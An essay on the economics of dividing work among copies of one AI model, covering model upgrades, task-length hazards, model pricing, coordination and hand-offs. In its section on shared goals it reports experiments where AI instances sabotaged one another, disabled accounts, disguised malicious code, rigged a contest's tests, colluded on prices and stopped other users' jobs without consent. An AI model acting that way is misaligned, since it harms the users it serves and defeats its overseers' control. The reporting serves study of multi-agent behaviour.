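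Newer models are much more capable, but upgrades still make performance worse on some tasks. Xu and Wu ran 900 questions from three tests fifty times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, but performance got reliably worse on 5 to 8.3% of the questions. If the stages of a firm's pipeline behaved like these questions, a firm with twenty stages should expect one or two to get worse after such an upgrade.

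The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking but barely changed it under looser marking, which allows small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice such a change, but a later stage that requires an exact format could fail.

Firms often cannot put off switching to a new model, because providers retire old ones. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) traced how GitHub software projects responded to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the switches came after the old model had shut down. Only 40% of the late switches that Kim's coders confirmed were repairs to working products, so not all of these projects had broken. Longer notice seems to help. About 14% of switches were late after one OpenAI service gave a year's warning, compared with 79 to 98% for Anthropic models with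 two to four months' warning.

Kim also found that more elaborate applications needed larger changes. The typical project that only sent prompts to a model added 6 lines of code. Projects with agents or tools added 63, and those that had fine-tuned a model added 693, because fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. Lines of code are a poor measure of time spent testing, but few of these projects seem to have tested much. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of these switches mentioned a set of tests. A firm that runs a model with downloadable weights avoids forced retirements, but it still has to retest to gain from newer models.

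The work of specifying and testing a pipeline depends on the number of stages and hardly at all on the number of workers, unlike the cost of hiring. Suppose each stage takes ten hours to specify and test, and two hours to retest for a new model. A twenty-stage pipeline then needs 200 hours at the start and another 40 each time the model changes. Spread over 10,000 similar insurance claims, the initial work comes to 72 seconds per claim. A research project that the firm will do only once needs the full 200 hours.

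## What is gained by dividing work among workers who all have the same skills?

Copying AI workers makes specialised jobs cheap to fill, but it also removes much of the reason to have them. Adam Smith gave three reasons for dividing labour in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), and Babbage later added a fourth. All four depend on facts about human workers, only some of which are also true of instances of a model.

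### Smith's three advantages

The first advantage Smith saw in dividing labor was greater dexterity. He wrote that a blacksmith who had never made nails could produce two or three hundred a day, while boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. An AI instance gets no such benefit, because repetition doesn't change its weights. A firm could fine-tune one copy for each stage, but then the workers would no longer be identical.

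The second advantage was the time saved by not switching between jobs. Smith's example was a country weaver who also farmed and lost time walking from loom to field and settling down again. With AI instances, more time is mostly lost by handing the next job to a new instance than by having the same one continue. An instance that has just finished the research already has the sources in its context when it starts drafting, whereas a new one has to read them. Moving work between steps also adds costs in factories. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) found that for many steps in making optical semiconductors, loading and unloading the machine accounted for more than 10% of the cost.

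Smith also thought that people who repeat one operation all day find easier ways to do it. He told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on a steam engine, and who tied a string to it so that the engine would move the valve and he could play. But an AI instance processing its thousandth invoice has no memory of the first 999 unless the firm puts them in its context.

But a firm can assign an AI instance to look for improvements directly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the training significantly faster, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. The successful agents did not first need to spend years doing one narrow task. Smith also credited many improvements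 to people who built machines for a living.

### When a longer step costs disproportionately more

Combemale and colleagues also give a general condition for when division pays, whether people or machines do the work. In their model, a firm cuts a sequence of tasks into steps and assigns a performer to each. Every cut adds a fragmentation cost, f, for the time and errors involved in passing on unfinished work. If p(l) is the cost of having one performer do a step of length l, cutting a job of length L in two pays when

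p(L) > p(l) + p(L − l) + f

Dividing work among workers with the same skills saves money only if the worker's cost of performing a step rises faster than proportionally with its length (a convex cost). Suppose an eight-hour job costs $80. If cost is proportional to length, two four-hour steps cost $40 each, so splitting the job saves nothing and any hand-off cost is a loss. If cost rises with the square of the length, the two steps cost $20 each, and splitting the job saves money as long as the hand-off costs less than $40.

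In a factory, the cost of a step can be convex in its length for two reasons. Longer steps require more able workers, whose wages may rise steeply with ability. And at large volumes, a worker with a short step can repeat it much faster. At Ford, the time before a worker repeated the same operations fell from 514 minutes to 2.3 when the company divided the work finely, and to 1.2 with the moving assembly line. Neither reason applies to copies of one AI model. The provider charges the same for a token in a hard step as in an easy one, and the model does not generate text faster when its assignment is narrower.

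The model also distinguishes generalists from specialists. A perfect generalist who can solve the hardest problem in a step can solve all the easier ones too, so only the hardest problem determines the step's difficulty. For a perfect specialist, every problem adds to the difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, doubling a step from ten expected problems to twenty raises the difficulty from 5 to 10 for the specialist, but only from 0.90 to 0.95 for the generalist. Combemale and colleagues had people in mind as the generalists and factory machines as the specialists. An AI instance that has every skill the job requires is closer to the generalist, so it should keep the whole job unless the job's length alone makes the instance less reliable or more expensive.

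### How success falls with length

There is some evidence that an AI agent's costs rise faster than the length of the task, which is the condition for saving money by splitting it. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2025, uses a METR chart to compare spending with the length of task an agent could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for one less than three times as long. Human costs rose almost in proportion to length. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be too high, but the shape of the curve still meets the condition for splitting.

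METR chooses tasks that are hard to split. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. At $13 an hour, two hours of work in short pieces would cost $26, but comparing that with GPT-5's $240 doesn't show that a firm could have bought the same result in short pieces.

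The penalty for length also seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the cost of an attempt is proportional to the task's length, doubling the length multiplied the cost per success by about 3.5 in March and 2.6 in October. With no penalty for length, the cost per success would only have doubled. The comparison is rough because the longer tasks may also be of different kinds, and success rates vary greatly by kind. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

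Even if long jobs fail more often, giving the second half to a fresh instance helps only if the risk of failure rises as an instance works. A common formula for the chance of completing a job of length t is

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)ᵏ]

Here s sets how long a job the agent can manage, and k determines how the risk of failure changes as the job proceeds. Suppose one instance would have a 50% chance of completing a job, but the firm gives each half to a fresh instance, whose risk starts again from the beginning of the curve.

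| Risk of failure as an instance works | k | Chance that both halves succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 40% |
| Stays the same | 1 | 50% |
| Rises | 2 | 71% |

A check between the halves would improve all three figures, but a single instance could stop for the same check.

Researchers disagree about which row describes AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk fitted METR's data well. He abandoned that view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If the risk does decline as a job goes on, splitting the job makes things worse.

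Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's kind of evidence can't settle the matter, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at 10% per hour on half its tasks and at 90% per hour on the other half. It fails on 50% of all tasks in the first hour. The remaining tasks are mostly easy, so it fails on only 18% of them in the second hour, even though the risk on each task hasn't changed.

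Zhao solved this by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk is constant, succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding in a single attempt at a two-hour task. If k is 2, it is as likely as succeeding in a single attempt at a task of about 1.4 hours. On METR's two public sets of results, this method gave typical k values of about 2.6 and 1.9 for the most capable models, which suggests that splitting would help.

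But those models date mostly from 2025, and the result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten most capable models in the newer set had a k clearly above 1. Longer tasks may also contain harder problems. If a research task depends on one difficult idea, the stage that has to supply it will be just as likely to fail after the task is divided.

Experiments that use longer versions of the same kind of task avoid some of this ambiguity. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate on simulated physical tasks fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4% as the tasks got longer. In Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents followed a chain in which they had to look up each link to find the next. The open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with sixteen. If the risk of failure per link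 were constant, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with sixteen. Current agents can complete much longer jobs than these, so the tests are better evidence of how success rates decline than of the task length at which the decline starts.

### A narrower context

Such declines may occur partly because an instance's context fills up with material it no longer needs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study of web-browsing agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the researchers put the same task inside a longer history. The necessary information still fit in the models' context windows. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on managing the context of coding agents, cites evidence that duplicate or outdated text makes a model worse at using the rest. An instance that receives only what its stage requires avoids this problem.

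A long context is also expensive, because an agent rereads everything it has accumulated at each turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a job of 100 turns involves reading about 5 million tokens. Two instances that take 50 turns each read about 2.5 million between them, or 2.8 million if the second also rereads a 5,000-token summary of the first half at every turn. The cost here is convex in the number of turns, although providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the saving from splitting the job. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similarly large totals in practice, with one coding model averaging 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem.

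A firm can make much the same saving without dividing the work, by having an instance replace its history with a summary and carry on. Both approaches can lose useful information. When Mittal shortened agents' history but kept the operations and number of turns the same, success fell faster as the jobs got longer. The agents were losing their earlier reasoning along with the clutter. A narrow context therefore helps when someone can tell in advance what the stage will need, which is easier for a tax calculation than for a research project.

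### Cheaper models for easier steps

A firm must use models with different prices to gain Babbage's advantage of paying for high skill only where a job needs it. Data Science Dojo, a training company, lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, against $3 and $15 for the weaker Sonnet 5.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes two ways of combining Fable 5 with the cheaper Sonnet 5 that Anthropic recommended in July 2026. In the first, Fable 5 plans the job and delegates the pieces to several Sonnet 5 instances. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, this achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost. This resembles de Prony's office, where a few expensive mathematicians directed many cheap human computers.

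In the second, Sonnet 5 does the whole job and asks Fable 5 for advice about once per task, so the work is still integrated. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the pair achieved about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost. The table's estimate of the cost of 100 tasks is based on the scores behind these percentages, as given by the podcast SuperDataScience.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost of 100 tasks |
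|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | 75 | $75 |
| Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5 | 84 | $140 |
| Fable 5 alone | 92 | about $220 |

Using the adviser solves nine more tasks for an extra $65, or about $7 each. Using Fable 5 throughout solves another eight for about $80 more, or $10 each. The mixed arrangement is therefore the cheapest of the three only if a failed task costs the firm between about $7 and $10. If an engineer has to spend an hour on each failed task, the firm should use Fable 5 for everything.

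Adding an adviser can also lower the total cost. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* reports an earlier test in which Sonnet, advised by the stronger Opus model, solved 2.7 percentage points more tasks than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task, presumably because it wasted less effort. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models. Sonnet 5 had a lower introductory price until the end of August, so if Anthropic used that price in July, the savings are smaller now.

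Gans's model of the Babbage firm suggests another reason to divide work, even among equally skilled workers. The firm assigns some questions to workers who reason out the answers at a cost, and others to workers who search existing knowledge and fill in the gaps, with some risk of error. But one AI model can do both by spending more tokens on the questions that need fresh reasoning, so a firm doesn't need separate workers for this.

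### Speed from parallel work

A firm in a hurry can divide a job among several instances that work at the same time. The limit on this gain is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who set out the argument behind it in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can proceed in parallel and N workers share that part equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]

Suppose a job takes one instance 100 hours, of which 80 can be split among copies and 20 must be done in order. Ten copies finish in 28 hours, 3.6 times as fast as one. A hundred finish in 20.8 hours (4.8 times as fast), and a thousand in 20.08 hours (4.98 times as fast). The last 900 copies save 43 minutes, and no number of copies can make the job five times as fast. If the firm could also split 10 of the 20 sequential hours among the copies, a thousand would finish 9.9 times as fast as one.

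The formula leaves out the time and tokens needed to divide the job and combine the results. If a thousand copies must each read a 50,000-token file, they read 50 million tokens in total, which costs $150 with Sonnet 5 before any discount. That may be a small price for finishing a large project several days earlier.

This speed comes from instances working at the same time, so a firm with many separate contracts can get it by having each instance handle whole contracts. If the firm has one large job instead, dividing it saves time when parts of it can be done simultaneously.

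Extra copies are also less useful if they all tend to find the same things. In the NanoGPT test, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour, and that the agents were better value than people only up to a budget of somewhere between zero and $3,000. METR reasons that if an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it does well at first and then runs out, so a second run that starts where the first ended will not double the gain.

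## Do copies of one model share the same goals?

A firm that divides a job among people has to make sure they work for the firm as well as for themselves. It audits expenses and pays bonuses, but still finds departments that hide problems to protect their budgets. If copies of one AI model all pursued the firm's goal, the firm could drop most of these precautions and could more easily manage work that was divided further.

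### The argument from conflicting interests

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied this idea to a company staffed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people can. He argued that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, and that almost all of this cost would disappear if every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted.

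One of Dai's examples concerns private information. A monopolist that knew the most each customer would pay could charge each of them a penny less and never lose a worthwhile sale. But customers would understate this figure if asked, so the monopolist sets one price for everyone and loses some customers. A department bidding for money has a similar reason to exaggerate its needs. Dai thinks copies with the same values could ask one another and get honest answers.

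Rohin Shah replied that when he worked at large companies, his aims didn't conflict with theirs, but the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining all of it might take a lot of effort even if every worker shared the company's aims. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests were the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had written that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

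The two agreed that AI services optimised for different tasks would probably have conflicting aims. If a firm fine-tuned a separate copy for each stage, the copies might therefore no longer share a goal.

The argument resumed in 2022, when John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, criticised proposals to solve hard problems by splitting them among a huge tree of workers with only a short time each. He expected the tree to fail as bureaucracies do. Dai objected that bureaucracies employ people with different interests. In his reading, the economic theories that explain large firms and inefficient markets all depend on such differences. Without them, most transaction costs (the costs of making and enforcing deals) would vanish, and the existence of large firms would be puzzling. Dai's claim is too strong as a description of economics, since the workers in Dessein and Santos's model share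 a goal and still have difficulty coordinating. But differing interests may be the source of most transaction costs.

### Credit, prices and persuasive messages

Wentworth had also studied theories of the firm, but came to think that a major limit on organisations is credit assignment, working out how much each contribution helped or harmed the result. Suppose a product sells badly after one worker surveyed the customers, another designed it and another ran the advertising. The firm needs to know what went wrong before it tries again. Three copies with the same goal would have no reason to shift the blame, as three people might, but they still might not know what went wrong. According to Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, the same problem arises whenever a project wants to reward people who build on earlier contributions, such as changes to shared code.

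*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes money as a kind of distributed algorithm for assigning credit. Economists usually explain prices as a way to get people with different goals to cooperate. Wentworth argued that prices would be useful even to people who share a single goal, because everyone can learn from them what a resource is worth elsewhere.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates often spent hours a week negotiating rules about what they could do. They agreed instead that anyone could do anything if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, a price based on the harm to the whole house. They trusted one another to report honestly, so the charge wasn't a defence against cheating, but it still saved a great deal of negotiation because nobody had to judge anyone else's reasons for going out.

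Dai accepted this, but pointed out that people with conflicting interests also distort the prices they quote, so some worthwhile deals fall through. He added that laborious calculation need not be a serious problem for an organisation with unlimited free labour. That second point is weaker for a real firm, which has to pay for every token.

Wentworth also drew on his experience of start-ups with about twenty employees. Most people there weren't trying to claim undeserved credit, yet the companies had plenty of coordination problems. This suggests that good intentions are not enough to prevent such problems. But the employees also differed in skill and knowledge, so his experience can't show how well twenty copies would coordinate.

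He also worried about persuasive messages. A worker near the bottom of a hierarchy might ignore the assigned task and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, each reader passes it to the level above, whether or not it is true.

For example, suppose 1,000 AI instances report to 100 others, which report to ten, which report to one. Each passes on only the most alarming message it receives, and 1% of the original reports are false but more alarming than any true one. Even if no instance lies, a false alarm then reaches about 10% of the hundred and 63% of the ten, and almost certainly reaches the top.

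Shah agreed that such selection could become a major problem, but he saw no good evidence that it would make teams of agents not worth having. He expected identical agents to have less politics even if they had human desires, and he thought an AI trained for a task need not have those desires. Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he did alone.

### How identical weights lead to different aims

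Dai's argument assumes that the copies serve the same person. Identical weights don't guarantee this, because a copy's behavior also depends on its context. Training might give every copy the same disposition to help its user, but copies with different users will pursue different aims, just as two lawyers with identical ethics will argue against each other if they represent opposing clients. A prompt that assigns a role can also narrow a copy's aim from the whole product to one part of it.

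Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which copies of one model received contradictory orders. In each run, three instances of a Claude model had to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another instance's work. Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

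In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 instances agreed to a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The more capable models did not always behave better, and their instances often locked other instances out before agreeing to a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 instances agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and in one of these the instance assigned to Rust looked for tests that would appear neutral but favour Rust. Dai had attributed this kind of distortion to conflicting interests, and here it occurred between copies with identical weights.

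Copies with the same weights can also compete more wastefully, because they may all choose the same tactic at once. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Yet copies can cooperate easily when it suits their separate aims. In a pricing game, instances told to maximise their own profits quickly agreed on minimum prices through a private channel. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny.

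### One agent for each user

Offices more often have a milder conflict, in which several people's reasonable requests compete for one resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models, comparing a single agent that served every user with teams that had a separate agent for each user.

In one group of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens. In one scenario, 92 jobs needed 288 million tokens in total, but the budget was 100 million. The researchers told their agents about deadlines and consequences, and the agents had to decide what to run. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

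| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Opus 5 agents never stopped or cut back another user's jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and these runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. An organisation can therefore get more done when one worker overrides another, though the user whose job was stopped or cut back may not consider that an improvement.

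These comparisons cannot separate the effect of conflicting aims from that of scattered information, because the single agent served everyone and saw everyone's requests. A test with shared code gives a better indication. Four users each wanted a software fix included in a release, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for all four. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, against 92% for a single agent. The teams rose to 97% when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent began by dropping the fix ranked last. They did about as well when they knew the order but had no lead.

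Each agent still served its own user, so a common ranking of the jobs was much of what the team had lacked. This supports Wentworth's view of what prices do, since a price also lets people compare their own needs with everyone else's. But the ranking came from a manager, so the manager's authority, as well as the information, may have helped settle the conflict. The test with a lead was also small, with five runs of each of three scenarios.

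Information also went missing when agents placed group orders for food or travel. When one user made a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish, the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had already been sent the request, but the request was in its context only 47 to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran Opus 5's failed cases with a rule that an agent must read its messages before ordering. The teams honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule, compared with 46% without it.

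Asking another agent for honest information was less reliable than Dai assumed. In 58% of the Opus 5 team runs and 53% of the Sonnet 5 runs, an AI judge found at least one claim about a person that the speaker's information didn't support. These claims may be careless rather than self-serving. Nobody compared the judge's decisions with those of human reviewers.

In a simulated clinic, each urgent patient had an agent, and booking the patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the agents were told more clearly to book urgent patients that day, act on information from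 other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent's success rate without these instructions was 84.3%.

### Teams with a shared goal

Copies can fail to combine what they know even when they have no conflicting aims. Anthropic asked groups of four instances to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but the facts known only to individual instances decisively favoured the right one. A single instance with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 instances chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. This supports Wentworth's claim that shared goals still leave an information problem, although the Mythos 5 result suggests that better models can reduce it.

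Copies can also avoid coordination by working on separate parts of a project. Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game, and all the resulting games were bad. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview instances got most of their changes into the shared code, but largely by sticking to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 instances worked extensively on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

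In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether a team made up of instances of one model makes the same choices as a single instance. They used five Claude models and ran each arrangement about thirty times. In the team version, a manager split a software job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't message one another.

One job was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

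With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The teams' programs also tended to cost less to run. Dividing the work therefore changed how agents with the same weights and instructions balanced lives against money, rather than making them worse programmers.

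The second job was a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't assume that a model whose copies work well together on one project will do so on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. They used an AI model to check from the transcripts whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather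 than assigning them at random. On the recommender, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the difference.

Staying within an assignment is often sensible, since a programmer who freely rewrites other people's modules can do a lot of damage. But when every programmer stays within an assignment, nobody looks after the whole program, even if the firm doesn't judge each programmer by a separate measure.

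On the sepsis job, having the programmers review one another's work didn't reliably help, nor did telling each of them that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The researchers also had the manager write a document setting out what safety required. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the safety score compared with an ordinary team, with all five models combined.

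| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The document hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program or noticed problems, though it seems to have made them more cautious within their own modules. The lead did get the team to test the program and fix its faults, but this required one programmer to take responsibility for the whole job again.

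## Does sharing weights make it cheap to hand work over?

Suppose one worker forecasts sales for a planned shop and another uses the forecast to choose a lease. The forecast is a single number, $2 million a year. The first worker based it on counts of passers-by, rejected a rival's sales figures because the rival also sells online, and assumed that the shop would open on Sundays. If the cheapest lease forbids Sunday trading, the forecast is wrong for that lease, and only someone who knows about the assumption will notice.

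A complete hand-off therefore includes the output, the reasons for it, the options the worker rejected and the assumptions that a later stage might break. Copies of one model share much of their background knowledge, so one doesn't have to explain to another what a lease is or how people usually forecast sales. But training ended before anyone planned the shop, so the weights contain nothing about this forecast. The second copy can guess how it would have done the forecast, but it can't tell whether the first copy did it that way.

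### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, Ought, a research non-profit, tested hand-offs between people to find out whether they could solve hard problems in pieces small enough for someone who doesn't understand the whole task. Volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website, that required both mathematical insight and a computer program. Each person had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of it. This continued until someone got the right answer, which the website could confirm.

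Over three months, Ought's 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four, working 48 hours in total. Ought thought one of them would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would be enough for one programmer to solve 32 problems.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the relay. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so many attempts stopped before using as much time as a person working alone might need. The players also had little practice. Ought did not run a rigorous comparison with solo programmers, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than a programmer working alone.

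The players' accounts are more informative than the score. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task they could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a one-line bug remained at the end. Ought thinks the program was too complex for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

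This is the reconstruction cost in Gans's model, and it is worst when turns are short. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for progress and a half-hour turn leaves twenty-two. An hour of progress then takes thirty ten-minute turns, or five hours, but three half-hour turns, or about an hour and a half.

Rohin Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. The proposed puzzle was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. Shah expected a relay to take more than fifty times as long as he would alone. If he needed five hours, the relay would need over 250, or 1,500 turns. He reasoned that explaining things is hard even between two copies of himself when only one knows the answer, and much harder between different people. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four and work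 out the answer. A participant later told John Wentworth that some problems were solved by someone who ignored the notes.

Shah's remark about copies was an intuition that nobody could test on him. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about thirty-minute turns. But he was right about the relay, and his reasoning implies that giving everyone the same skills would have removed only part of the difficulty.

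### Why short descriptions leave things out

Engineers try to keep hand-offs small with abstractions, simplified descriptions that let people use a part without knowing how it works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has worked on many engineering teams, argues that all abstractions leak, meaning that the hidden details turn out to matter. In his experience, ten people can design a better product than any one of them could, but they have to constantly explain things to one another until they all understand much the same things. He expects that a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would fail completely.

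In his last engineering job, Byrnes often worked on the algorithms, the laser, the chips and the customer's requirements, although he wasn't the best person at any of them. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with the laser was to change the algorithm. Sometimes a problem with a chip went away when someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. A specialist given only the laser's specifications could not have known to change the algorithm.

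Byrnes also compares splitting up a line of thought to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving. If a colleague later suggests an idea that failed last week, the presenter isn't there to say so, and probably left the failure out of the report because it didn't seem relevant yet.

"All" is too strong, since de Prony's human computers could fill in their sheets without knowing the formula. But Byrnes's evidence comes from highly interdependent design work, where nobody can write a short specification that stays sufficient. He concludes that such work is very hard unless one brain holds most of the relevant knowledge. A firm can copy an AI instance's context, but not the contents of a person's brain.

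### Forking an instance

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can start other instances, called subagents, to do part of a job. An ordinary subagent starts with some standing instructions about the project and a message describing its task. A fork starts with the whole conversation so far and the same model and tools. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks that would take a lot of explaining to a fresh subagent, and for trying several approaches to the same problem at once. OpenAI's Codex can also fork subagents. *Capture the lifecycle*, a 2026 paper on managing agents' memory, describes how these subagents inherit the parent's history and then work independently.

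Forking would let AI instances hand over work in a way no human team can. If the instance that made the sales forecast forked, the copy choosing the lease would start with the Sunday assumption in its context, and nobody would have had to guess that it might matter.

Passing information back from a fork is harder than passing it to one. The original conversation receives only the fork's final result, not its intermediate steps. If ten forks each spend an hour on a different part of a project, the firm ends up with ten instances that share the original background but each have only their own part of the new work in context. To combine this information, another instance has to read their reports, which may omit something, or their full transcripts, which uses more tokens.

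A firm can also bring back an instance that has finished its task. In Claude Code, a resumed subagent keeps its full history, including its reasoning and the results of every tool it used. This partly answers Byrnes's complaint, because the colleague who left the meeting can return remembering all of the earlier work. But the finished instance can't object unless it is asked, as a colleague still in the room could, so the instance choosing the lease must first suspect that something is wrong with the forecast.

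Giving a subagent all of the orchestrator's context isn't always best. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared subagents that received none of that context, all of it, or a selection, while keeping the model, tools and instructions the same.

| Difficulty of task | No context | Full context | Selected context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| Middle | 81% | 78% | 89% |
| Hardest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

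The percentages suggest that the test was small, so the gap between no context and full context at the middle level could come from a single task. The advantage of selected context is a little larger, which fits the evidence that irrelevant material distracts models. But an orchestrator can select well only if it can tell what the subagent will need. Anthropic advises users to stay in the main conversation for phases that share a lot of context, such as planning, writing and testing a program.

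### Passing internal states instead of text

While a model works, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, and its written messages leave out some of that information. Researchers have therefore tried passing the numbers directly from one agent to another, which they call latent communication.

*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares this to telepathy. In its example, one agent recommends taking a car to the airport because of luggage and speed, and another recommends a train because of speed and punctuality. The system records the agents' internal states and uses a small trained network to separate the considerations they share (speed) from those that only one has. It then gives each agent the considerations relevant to it, as lists of numbers, before the agent answers again.

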